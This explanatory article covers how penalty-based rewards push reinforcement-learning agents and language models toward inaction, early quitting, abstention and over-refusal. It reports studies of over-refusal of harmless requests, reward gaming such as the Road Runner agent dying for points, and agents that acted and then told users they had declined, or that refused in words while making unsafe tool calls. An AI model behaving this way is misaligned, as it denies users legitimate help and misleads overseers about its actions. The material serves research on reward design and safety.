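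The 2020 paper instead recommended log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative and did best in its grid worlds. In Wang's tests, this supposedly neutral formula scored close to zero on three of the four tasks that end with a fall. A likely reason, which Kostrikov and colleagues had already given, is that the discriminator easily tells a beginner from an expert early in training, so most of the rewards are negative and the agent learns to end its runs early.

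### A safety cut-off as a way to quit

The same bias appears when a designer writes the rewards by hand. In *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, Kobayashi (2023) studied a task where an agent balances two poles joined end to end and normally earns up to 10 points per step until they fall. Kobayashi measured the effect of subtracting 10 from every reward, so that none was positive.

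With negative rewards and the usual rule that everything after the end of a run counts as zero, the average score, measured in the original points, fell from about 5,500 to 36 for one learning algorithm and from about 8,700 to 36 for another. A score of 36 is only about four steps' worth, because the agents had learned to drop the poles immediately. When Kobayashi changed the learning rule to assign a low value to the end of a run, the two algorithms scored about 6,000 and 8,100 with the same negative rewards.

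Kobayashi also tested a real robot, a chain of five motorised joints hanging from a bar. The task was to swing as widely as possible with all the joints moving together. Every reward was negative, and a trial ended in failure if any motor drew more than one ampere. Under the usual rule, the robot learned to reach this limit as fast as it could. With the low value for endings, it learned to swing while keeping the current down. Each method had only three trials, but the result shows how triggering a failure cut-off can become the easiest way to stop losing points.

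### The Road Runner agent

A famous case that looks like quitting has more in common with the robot that loops to collect bonuses. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes an agent playing Road Runner, a 1980s video game, that "kills itself at the end of level 1 to avoid losing in level 2", which suggests that the agent is escaping a future penalty.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), the source for that entry, gives a different reason. If the agent died at exactly the right moment, the game made it repeat part of the first level. It earned more points there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. Those extra points explain the behavior without any penalty for losing on the second level.

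Saunders and colleagues call dying a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the policy lowered the score, although a very different policy would have scored higher. A player who mastered the second level could have earned more by moving on to it. In the looping example, by contrast, no amount of skill would have made finishing worthwhile.

### Making failure cost more than any success

A designer can use penalties alone to prevent both inaction and early quitting. *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (Bakker, Massoli and colleagues, 2024) does this for an agent that helps search for good engineering designs, such as the best position for an antenna. At each step, the agent chooses whether to call a slow, accurate simulator or rely on a fast approximation. The search succeeds when the design reaches a target level of quality. It fails if it first reaches 1,000 steps or uses up its allowed simulator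 calls (50 in most of the experiments).

Bakker and colleagues wanted the agent to make as few simulator calls as possible, so they subtracted one point for each call and gave zero for every other step. They saw that with these rewards alone, the agent could get the highest possible return, zero, by never calling the simulator, even if the search then failed. The delivery robot had the same problem with collisions.

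To solve it, they added a penalty at the end of every failed search. If L is the call budget and the agent has made l calls, the penalty is (L − l) + 1. The total return for a failure is then

−l − (L − l) − 1 = −(L + 1).

With a budget of 50 calls, every failed search scores −51, whether the agent made no calls or all 50. A successful search with 12 calls scores −12, and no success can score below −50, so the agent does best by succeeding with as few calls as it can. After training, it needed up to ten times fewer calls than the methods Bakker and colleagues compared it with.

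This design has no positive rewards, but it sets a positive goal, because the agent can avoid the largest loss only by reaching the target. Never calling the simulator had given the best possible return, but under this design it gave the worst, unless the fast approximation was good enough to reach the target alone.

This design never rewards the caution that suited the delivery robot. If an attempt has a probability p of succeeding with n calls, its value is −51 + p(51 − n), which is better than −51 for any chance of success. That is reasonable when a failed attempt only wastes computing time, but it would be a poor rule for a robot that might run into someone.

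The design also depends on not discounting later rewards and penalties, and Bakker and colleagues set the discount factor to 1. With a factor of 0.99, a penalty of 51 at the end of a 1,000-step search would count for about 0.002 at the start, while a call on the first step would still lose a full point. An agent that never called the simulator would again score better than one that succeeded but needed an early call.

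## What happens when agents are trained on penalties

An agent in training tries actions and adjusts its policy according to the points they earn. Because it doesn't calculate the best policy for its objective, it can settle on one that is much worse. Penalties affect this search because an agent that has lost points for an action tries it less often, even if the action would later have led to a higher score.

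### An attacker that stopped exploring

The network attacker that scored zero, from *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, had this problem in a simulated network of ten machines. It could exploit weaknesses to collect credentials, but to move through the network it had to use those credentials to connect to another machine and take it over. Many combinations of machine, port and credentials were invalid. When each invalid action was penalized by one point, the agent never tried to connect.

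Whenever the agent chose an invalid action, the software carried out a random valid one instead. An agent that kept the random action's reward scored 283, though it sometimes received credit for an action it had not chosen, which made valid and invalid choices hard to tell apart. An agent that received zero reward for that step scored 359, because it could keep trying connections without being penalized until one worked.

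From then on, the researchers gave invalid actions zero reward. In a later evaluation, an attacker trained with the same algorithm averaged 321. The difference between 359 and 283 may therefore be partly chance, but the gap between either score and zero is too large to be explained by chance.

*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) raises a similar concern about language models that call external tools. Strong penalties for tool use early in training may lead a model to avoid tools altogether instead of learning when they help.

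### Learning by comparison with other attempts

Li and Shi use group-relative training on language-model agents, for which it is now the most common method. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average score. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

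Suppose a model makes four attempts at a task, where success earns 1 point and failure earns 0. If one attempt succeeds, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempt has an advantage (its score minus the average) of 0.75 and each of the others has −0.25. If all four fail or all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. On one set of multi-stage file-handling tasks, 65 per cent of Li and Shi's training rounds were wasted on groups in which every attempt failed.

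A penalty can break the tie. If two of the four failed attempts ran a destructive command and lost a point each, the average is −0.5. The destructive attempts then have an advantage of −0.5, and the other two have 0.5. Training makes the harmless failures more likely, including any attempt in which the agent did nothing. If this happens in group after group, with no successes to reinforce a different policy, the agent drifts into the inaction trap.

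Li and Shi state the general condition in terms of variance, a measure of how much scores differ. If O is the outcome reward, Φ is an additional score for what the agent does along the way, and β is the weight on that score, the variance within a group is

Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ).

When every attempt fails, O is the same for all of them, so the first and last terms are zero. The model can then learn only from differences in Φ. Penalties usually create these differences early in training, because some attempts break a rule and others don't.

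### Penalties without an outcome reward

Li and Shi tested which signals could train an agent by themselves. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove mathematical statements in Lean, a programming language whose software checks each step of a proof, using five scoring schemes with three runs each. One scheme subtracted points for steps that Lean rejected and gave none for a finished proof. The success rate fell to essentially zero in all three runs. According to Li and Shi, this happened because the easiest way to avoid a rejected step is not to attempt the proof, which is also what the optimality argument predicts.

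Three schemes had no penalties. One gave credit for any valid step, another for reducing the number of goals left to prove, and the third for reducing that number in a proof that eventually succeeded. The model kept proving theorems in every run under all three. The fifth scheme combined the penalty with a credit, which did not reliably offset it. Success reached 100 per cent in one run but collapsed in the other two.

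Results varied so much at this scale that Li and Shi report only which schemes survived, not how large the differences were. Zero success also doesn't prove that a model has stopped trying. In another of their theorem-proving runs, the training updates became so large that success fell to zero and never recovered. The penalty-only collapse is good evidence for the inaction trap because it happened in every run, though there were only three.

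### Penalties alongside an outcome reward

Li and Shi's recommended method keeps the reward for finishing the task and adds a program that checks each action against fixed rules. The program penalizes actions that break a rule and credits actions that meet an obligation, such as completing a required check. The rules cover conduct that does not determine whether the task succeeds. For example, an agent can resolve a billing dispute whether or not it calls outside business hours, so a reward for the outcome alone gives it no reason to avoid such calls.

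They tested the method on TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which an agent types real commands into an isolated computer system. The program penalised destructive commands, such as deleting a database. A model with 4 billion parameters produced these averages over five training runs:

| | Outcome reward and penalties | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |
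| Task success | 9.7% | 12.2% |

The difference in success was within the normal variation between runs. The penalised agent took about three times as many productive actions, so it had not reduced harm by becoming passive. But neither agent succeeded often, so the experiment can't show whether the penalties would hinder an agent that usually completes its tasks. The full method also gives credits for good actions, which may explain some of the extra activity.

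An experiment on software repair makes that explanation more plausible. An 8-billion-parameter model fixed essentially no bugs, so the outcome reward gave it nothing to learn from. With that reward alone, it took about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. With penalties and credits added, it took 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, but still fixed nothing. Li and Shi acknowledge that the credits directly rewarded running tests and editing code. The credits are therefore the most likely reason that the agent stayed active.

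### Four rules for designing a penalty

From these experiments Li and Shi derive four rules:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can check, never a lack of progress.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act, and never train on a penalty alone.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the corresponding correct action.
4. Make sure that the agent can discover the correct action early in training and cannot fake it.

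The third rule matters because an agent learns from a penalty what to avoid but not what to do instead. When Li and Shi removed the credits, agents learned the rules more slowly and less reliably.

Rewarding an action has no effect if the agent never tries it. In one test, an agent had to read an access-control file and request permission before it could write to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the computer reported success but wrote nothing. The agent never read the access-control file, even with the rule in its prompt, and every training method based only on rewards failed completely. After training that included a single demonstration, the agent succeeded every time on new versions of the task.

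Li and Shi also replaced the fixed rules with a judge, a copy of the model that looked for violations in the agent's behaviour. The judge caught every violation, but about 6 per cent of its accusations were false. Agents trained with it never completed the task and still committed about 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 under the fixed rules. Task success under the fixed rules averaged 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what one perfect run and two complete failures would give. Li and Shi's claim that the fixed rules were decisive in every run is therefore too strong for task success.

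An outcome reward does not always prevent inaction. In a simulation of airline customer service, success depended on what the customer wanted and what the airline's policy allowed. Li and Shi added general rules of good procedure, such as confirming before making a change. The agent learned to avoid breaking these rules by not making the risky changes at all, even though success still earned a reward. Rules drawn from the airline's own procedures did not lead to this inaction, but on average agents trained with them did no better than agents trained on outcomes alone. The second rule therefore needs a qualification. Penalties must not apply to actions the agent has to risk in order to succeed, unless it can easily learn the permitted way to do them.

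### Credit for verified progress

Lean can detect progress as well as errors because it tracks how many goals remain in a proof. In one algebra problem, the number falls from three to two, one and then zero, and Li and Shi rewarded the model for each drop. Among failed attempts, those that got further scored higher, so the model could learn even from a group in which no attempt finished the proof.

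The researchers measured how many rounds of training a model needed to prove 90 per cent of a set of algebra theorems. They ran each method five times, and the averages leave out runs in which training broke down.

| Model and optimiser | Signal | Rounds needed | Breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, Muon | Progress credit | 4.4 | 0 of 5 |
| 4 billion parameters, Muon | Outcome only | 7.0 | 1 of 5 |
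| 30 billion parameters, Muon | Progress credit | 5.4 | 0 of 5 |
| 30 billion parameters, Muon | Outcome only | 8.5 | 3 of 5 |
| 30 billion parameters, AdamW | Outcome only | 19.2 | 0 of 5 |

The optimiser is the procedure that adjusts the model after each round. The credit made learning faster and more dependable but hardly changed the final result, since runs that did not break down ended with success rates of 97 to 100 per cent under every method. An earlier single run had shown a speed-up of 2.4 times, but the effect reversed when Li and Shi repeated the run.

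Giving a model credit for partial progress works only if it sometimes makes some. For software repair, the obvious measure is the share of failing tests that a fix makes pass. Two-thirds of the 48 bugs Li and Shi examined had only one failing test, so partial credit was impossible. On the others, a 30-billion-parameter model made 156 attempts without making any failing test pass, so the credit was always zero and gave the model nothing to learn from.

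All these experiments used small models on substitutes for the phone calls and support work that motivated the research. Li and Shi expect the mechanism, but not the exact numbers, to carry over to real work. Li works for Pine AI, which sells an assistant that makes such calls, so a replication by researchers with no stake in the product would be useful.

### A model that stopped answering

Training can also lead to inaction when the objective rewards success. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) scored a language model +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. By the same calculation as for the delivery robot, the model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ).

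Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering a set of easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer those questions, it still got 94 to 97 per cent right. The median stayed at 1.000 in a control experiment that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, so it was losses on the hard questions that had taught the model to stop answering the easy ones too.

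The collapse lasted because the model learned less as it answered less often. If p is the probability of answering, each update to the decision whether to answer is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.008 when p is 0.008. Designers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This should pull the model back, but its effect shrinks by the same factor. As the model answers less, its average score rises towards zero, so a graph of the reward seems to show improvement.

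In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps, then recovered. Che and colleagues designed the mixture of questions to meet their conditions for collapse, and the model had to choose with its first word whether to answer or refuse. A model that refuses in its own words might behave differently.

Group-relative training can add another problem, because it often divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that only one of G attempts gives an answer, which scores r, and the others score zero. The average is r/G and the standard deviation is |r|√(G − 1)/G, so the advantage of the answer is

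(r − r/G) ÷ (|r|√(G − 1)/G) = ±√(G − 1).

The size of r cancels out in the division, so a wrong answer with a 9-point penalty has the same effect on training as one with a 1-point penalty. With a penalty of 4.5, the model should answer only when it is at least 82 per cent likely to be right. But once answers are this rare, training reinforces answering whenever that likelihood is above 50 per cent. The collapse in the experiments had a different cause, since the researchers used a method without this division.

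### When penalising a lack of progress works

Li and Shi's advice against penalising a lack of progress applies to penalties that an agent can escape by stopping. Stopping doesn't let an agent escape a penalty for ending without success, such as the one in the design that gave every failed simulator search a larger penalty than any successful one.

Zhu and colleagues trained mathematics models only on wrong answers and counted a blank response as wrong, so the models were penalised for not answering. This training raised the share of test problems that one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved at the first attempt from 63.2 to 75.7 per cent. The best standard method, which also used right answers, reached 76.6 per cent.

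In group-relative training, a penalty of 1 for failure is equivalent to a reward of 1 for success. If one attempt in four succeeds, the penalty gives scores of 0, −1, −1 and −1, which average −0.75. Subtracting the average gives advantages of 0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each failure, the same as with the reward. With either one, the model therefore learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Zhu and colleagues' method does not subtract the average, so a model can still learn from such a group by making each wrong answer less likely.

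The CyberBattleSim researchers trained a defender that could never score above zero. It lost whatever the attacker gained, plus 5,000 points if less than 60 per cent of the network stayed available, which kept it from shutting everything down. Doing nothing lowered its score because the attacker kept advancing, and the defender learned to protect the network. It reduced one trained attacker's average score from 321 to 127. Against an attacker too weak to make progress, however, an idle defender would have scored as well as a skilled one.

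Even a penalty for each unproductive step can work if doing nothing also incurs it. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on household tasks in a text-based simulation, with a reward for completing each task. They subtracted one-fortieth of that reward whenever an action led to an observation the agent had already seen in that episode. Repeating a failed action produces the same message, so the agent had to reach a new state to avoid the penalty. It couldn't avoid the penalty by quitting, because each episode continued until the agent succeeded or had taken 50 steps.

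Dupty and colleagues compared two otherwise identical agents, one trained with this penalty and one without, after 100 training steps. In rooms that neither had seen before, the agent trained with the penalty repeated an observation in 37 per cent of steps, compared with 62 per cent for the other. It found the object it needed in 86 per cent of episodes, compared with 65 per cent, and completed more tasks. An agent can still avoid the penalty by exploring aimlessly. When the researchers examined a fully trained agent's failures, they found that it had kept visiting new states until it ran out of steps.

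Other recent methods penalise empty actions directly. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) subtracts a point for steps such as commands that do nothing or consecutive repetitions, and uses separate positive rewards to get the agent to work on the task. *My FAULT* (2026) penalises steps diagnosed as faulty. The share of steps that did nothing fell from 3.0 to 1.7 per cent during training with this method, but rose from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent with ordinary group-relative training. Each figure comes from a single run, so the penalties may not have caused the difference.

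## Language models that refuse or abstain

A chatbot acts by writing, so its null policy is to refuse. Suppose a judge subtracts points for harmful content and checks nothing else. The reply "I can't help with that" then scores zero, the best possible score, whether the user asked how to build a bomb or how to bake a cake. If answering carries even a slight risk of a penalty, refusing has the higher expected score, as staying parked does for the delivery robot.

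This judge counts only the harm in what the chatbot writes. A judge that also counted the harm of not answering would penalise some refusals, such as refusing to tell somebody what to do after an overdose.

The AI company Anthropic trained an assistant on crowdworkers' judgements of which replies were helpful and which were harmless. The assistant often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic's 2022 paper *Constitutional AI* attributes this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The company's next training method aimed for an assistant that explains its objections instead of dodging the question.

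### Measuring over-refusal

*Over-refusal* is when a model refuses a request it could have met safely. Benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench measure it with harmless prompts that look harmful, like a programmer's question about how to kill a process. The score is the share of prompts the model refuses. A model that answers everything gets the best possible score, zero, so researchers also need to test models on harmful prompts.

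Recent models refuse few of the prompts in the older tests, which *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as close to saturated for the models it examined, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a harder set, OR-Bench-Hard, users of Opus 5 would have received no answer to 23.6 per cent of prompts. The model refused 6.2 per cent, and a separate classifier that screens requests for danger blocked the other 17.4 per cent. Training the model to be more helpful would therefore not have changed the outcome for most of the unanswered prompts.

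Some models still often refuse harmless requests about biology. *RefusalBench* (2026) put 12 harmless biology research prompts to Anthropic's models five times each. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7 per cent. Refusal rates can also depend heavily on how researchers present the task. Amazon's Nova Pro refused only 0.6 per cent of a larger set that included riskier prompts, but it refused 86.7 per cent of the same set under a different framing.

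### Scoring factual answers

A model can also avoid false statements by declining to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods, are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), describes an extreme case in which a program has a calculator and a fixed list of answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use.

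Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence target, t, together with the scoring rule. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. By the same calculation as for the delivery robot, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above t. A target of 75 per cent gives a penalty of 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.)

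The table compares this rule with two simpler ones, for a model that is 40 per cent sure of one answer and 90 per cent sure of another.

| Points for a right and a wrong answer | Answering when 40% sure | Answering when 90% sure | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 and −3 | −1.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0 and −3 | −1.8 | −0.3 | 0 |

If errors carry no penalty, a model scores better on average by guessing than by abstaining whenever it has some chance of being right. Abstaining is the best choice when right answers earn no credit, just as staying in the charging bay was for the robot. Only the middle rule makes the best choice depend on how sure the model is.

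Most benchmarks use the first rule. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". This affects training when developers also train on a benchmark's questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a model trained on right answers alone never gets a reward for declining to answer.

Scoring models only on accuracy can also make a less reliable model look better. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the work, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong, yet its accuracy is slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often abstains and makes far fewer errors. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, including whether wrong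 answers were penalized, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two.

Designers can reward abstaining instead of penalising errors. If a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns t points and a wrong answer earns nothing, the model should again answer only when its probability of being right is above t. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave expressions of uncertainty the same credit as right answers, which sets t to 1 and makes constant abstention optimal. After training, however, the model abstained on only 55.2 per cent of the questions in one factual test and 27.5 per cent in another. The paper's explanation is that the model's behaviour changed least if it kept giving the answers it was confident about. Here too, training stopped short of the policy that the objective favoured, but this time the designers benefited.

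*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without severely reducing accuracy, particularly in larger models.

### Whether models follow the scoring rule

Stating a target does not ensure that a model applies it. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with stated targets. According to Moon's summary of the results in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), all four abstained more as the target rose, but at targets of 75 and 90 per cent they all scored lower than a model that never answered. At the 75 per cent target, therefore, fewer than 75 per cent of their answers were right.

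Moon then tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a target of 75 per cent, they also scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. But with that line in place, the models barely responded to the stakes, as raising the target from 50 to 90 per cent changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

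Moon tested whether poor self-knowledge was the cause by telling the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right and asking whether to give it. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following the rule exactly. Small models may be worse at this than large ones, but the experiment shows that a high abstention rate is not evidence of good judgement about when to abstain.

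### Rewarding a safe answer instead of a refusal

Rewarding a chatbot for helping serves the same purpose as rewarding the robot for deliveries. OpenAI's earlier safety training taught models to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) replaces this with *safe completions*, a method that scores the model's response.

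One of the paper's examples is a question about the electrical settings for igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had learned to refuse, gave full calculations when the question read like an engineering problem, but refused outright when the same request was worded more suspiciously. GPT-5, trained with safe completions, withheld the figures even when the wording sounded innocent, but it pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for the equipment supplier.

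The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the second, reinforcement learning, one grader scores the reply's safety, s, from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness, h, from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s.

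A dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, because s is zero. A bare refusal is completely safe but gets little reward because h is low. The helpfulness grader also gives credit for indirect help, such as suggesting safe alternatives, so the model can get a reasonable reward even when it must not do what the user asked.

Suppose a bare refusal scores 0.1 and a refusal with good alternatives scores 0.5. A full answer scores 1 if the safety grader accepts it and 0 otherwise. The full answer then has a higher expected score than the bare refusal if its chance of passing is above 10 per cent, but it needs a chance above 50 per cent to beat the helpful refusal. Giving credit for helpful refusals therefore makes the model less likely to answer in full, though the user gets some help either way.

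Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in this part of the training, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe completions made replies safer when the user's purpose was unclear, and left safety about the same otherwise. Among safe replies, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, but only slightly for harmless and unclear ones.

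The gain is large partly because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark by definition. But human reviewers, who judged 2,000 of the prompts without seeing OpenAI's safety policy, also found the new method's replies more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent. They rated 90 per cent of its replies safe, compared with 87 per cent for the refusal-trained version. There is good evidence that safe completions improve replies to risky requests, but weaker evidence that they reduce over-refusal of ordinary requests, where the controlled comparison left less room for improvement.

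### Unhelpfulness as a cost in Claude's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses the same problem through a written description of the values and conduct the company wants from the model. Anthropic uses the document in training. It treats failing to help as a real loss, though sometimes a justified one, and warns against habits such as refusing requests because of unlikely harms, adding needless caveats and assuming that the user means harm.

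The constitution also contains a short list of absolute prohibitions. These are purely negative requirements, so Claude can always obey them by refusing, though the constitution adds that a refusal is not automatically safe in other respects. For less extreme cases, it suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best reply for the whole group. If the possible harm is severe enough, Claude should refuse even if almost all the senders are innocent. If the harm is minor and the benefit large, Claude may answer even if many of the senders are not innocent.

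The constitution states a policy and includes no experiment measuring how much it reduces over-refusal. The biology results for Claude Opus 4.7, released later, suggest that refusals can persist in some fields even when a policy states the downsides of refusing.

### Training with competing rewards

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, tried to reduce over-refusal by changing how a model reasons before it answers. They found that open models rarely considered harmful ways of fulfilling a request, and that when the models did, their final answers also tended to become harmful. Kim and Kumar wanted a model that could explore a dangerous interpretation and then return to a safe answer, hoping this would help it tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

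On harmful prompts, they therefore gave the model two opposing rewards. Its private reasoning earned more for harmful content, up to a cap, while its final answer earned more for being safe. A refusal would earn the maximum reward for the final answer, so they mixed in harmless prompts and rewarded helpfulness on those to keep the model from refusing everything.

The first version added the two rewards and applied the total to the whole reply. The reasoning grew steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. The researchers fixed this by applying one reward only to the reasoning and the other only to the answer.

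The final model, SEAR-1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters. Kim and Kumar combined how well it resists attacks and how readily it answers harmless prompts that look suspicious into one score, and it got 0.930 out of a maximum of 1. The same starting model scored 0.892 when they trained it on the same prompts without a reward for harmful reasoning, and an earlier model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.909.

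Both versions learned from harmless prompts, so the comparison suggests that the competing reward helped. But the combined score does not show how much of the gain came from fewer refusals. The method also deliberately produces harmful text in the reasoning, which a developer would have to hide from users.

### Agents that should sometimes stop

An agent with tools can do damage before it writes its reply. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a travel agent told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Models cancelled the flight, found no suitable replacement, and then told the user that the rebooking had failed.

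One benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In the first task of each pair, the agent should act. The second is the same except for one change that gives the agent a reason to stop, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that disagree. To pass the second task, the agent must withhold the critical action and also refuse or ask for clarification. A pair counts only if the agent gets both tasks right, so an agent that always refuses or always acts scores zero.

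| Model | Right when it should act | Right when it should abstain | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining than at acting. In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74 per cent of the failures happened after a tool had already returned information that gave the agent a reason to stop. The agents were not noticeably more careful when an action would change something. They abstained correctly on 58.5 per cent of tasks that involved such actions and 61.8 per cent of tasks that asked only for information.

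### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Three studies from autumn 2026 found that a model's written judgement can differ from what it does with a tool. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched requests, first as ordinary chat and then with tools that handled, for example, bank transfers and medical records. Depending on the model, 10 to 52 per cent of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. The tool version also asked for specific tools by name, so the wording may explain part of the difference.

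Command R 7B, the model with the lowest rate, appeared safe partly because it seldom used tools. It made a tool call on 11 per cent of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. On harmless requests it made a call 40 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B.

Gupta and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models and found that a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five when tools were available. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented some unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the models from calling tools rather than by making their calls safer. Strengthening it further almost eliminated unsafe calls, but only at levels that also suppressed harmless tool use or damaged the models' writing.

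Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven small open models a web address and a harmful request that the page would help fulfil. In 33.6 per cent of the calls the models made to fetch the page, they also wrote a refusal. Fetching a page changes nothing by itself, so these calls are less serious than an unauthorised payment. But a developer who read only the replies would have missed them.

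Counting only tool calls can also make a model look more cautious than it is. Mistral 7B fetched the page for only 7.8 per cent of harmful requests, but when it did not fetch the page, it often gave a harmful answer from memory. Overall, 67.2 per cent of its replies were harmful.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, found cases in which three open models correctly labelled an action as one to block but still ranked it above the alternatives. The models still contained the information needed to recognise the danger when they chose an action. The researchers could push a model's judgement strongly towards "block" by altering its internal activity, but this affected its choice of action only 1.0 to 3.6 per cent as much as a change aimed directly at that choice. They measured which action each model preferred, without letting it carry the action out. The result still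 gives reason to doubt that teaching a model to recognise unsafe actions is enough to stop it from taking them.

### Too much action or too little

In AgentAbstain, the average model was right 21 percentage points more often when it should act than when it should abstain, but this gap overstates how much agents lean towards acting. Of the runs where an agent should have abstained, it went ahead in about 22 per cent. In another 17.8 per cent, it took no critical action but failed because it did not say that it was declining. The 22 per cent is close to the 19 per cent of tasks that agents failed when they should have acted, and some of those failures may have been botched attempts rather than inaction.

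Unwarranted actions can still do much more harm than missed ones. In one simulated task, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the account didn't have enough money. In 2.6 per cent of the runs where the agent should have abstained, it took the action or delivered the result and then told the user that it had declined.

Adding a safety check can make an agent refuse harmless tasks. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) had agents plan, check for danger, and then either act or call a refusal tool. With this procedure, GPT-5 refused 24 per cent of harmless tasks, up from 0. Its average score for harmful behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.11 to 0.06. Its average score on harmless tasks also fell, from 0.68 to about 0.55, if each refused task counts as zero.

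The evidence from factual questions is also mixed. The four leading models that scored lower than they would have by always abstaining were answering too often for the stated targets. On another test, *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, which the paper calls over-abstention. But declining is a mistake only when the model would probably have been right, and the abstention rate alone doesn't show how often that was the case.

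Whether models are too cautious or not cautious enough seems to depend on the kind of request. Models still hold back too often when a harmless request concerns a dangerous subject, as in the biology tests. They go ahead too often when a routine task has a missing detail or a contradiction but its subject gives no sign of danger. Making models generally more cautious or more willing to act would correct one of these errors and worsen the other.

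Training can make an overcautious agent refuse fewer harmless tasks, but it can also make the agent refuse fewer harmful ones. After Agarwal and colleagues trained Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, with their method, the share of harmless tasks it refused fell from 43 to 19 per cent, and the share of harmful tasks it refused fell from 94 to 88 per cent.

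## Penalties for side effects

An agent can complete a routine task and still damage something that its objective doesn't cover. Suppose a vase stands on the delivery robot's shortest route, and the robot is scored only on how quickly it delivers the parcel. The highest-scoring policy is to drive through the vase, because going around it takes longer.

The designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but the building also contains cables, potted plants and thousands of other things, and nobody will think of them all. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) compare this problem to the frame problem, the old difficulty in AI of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged.

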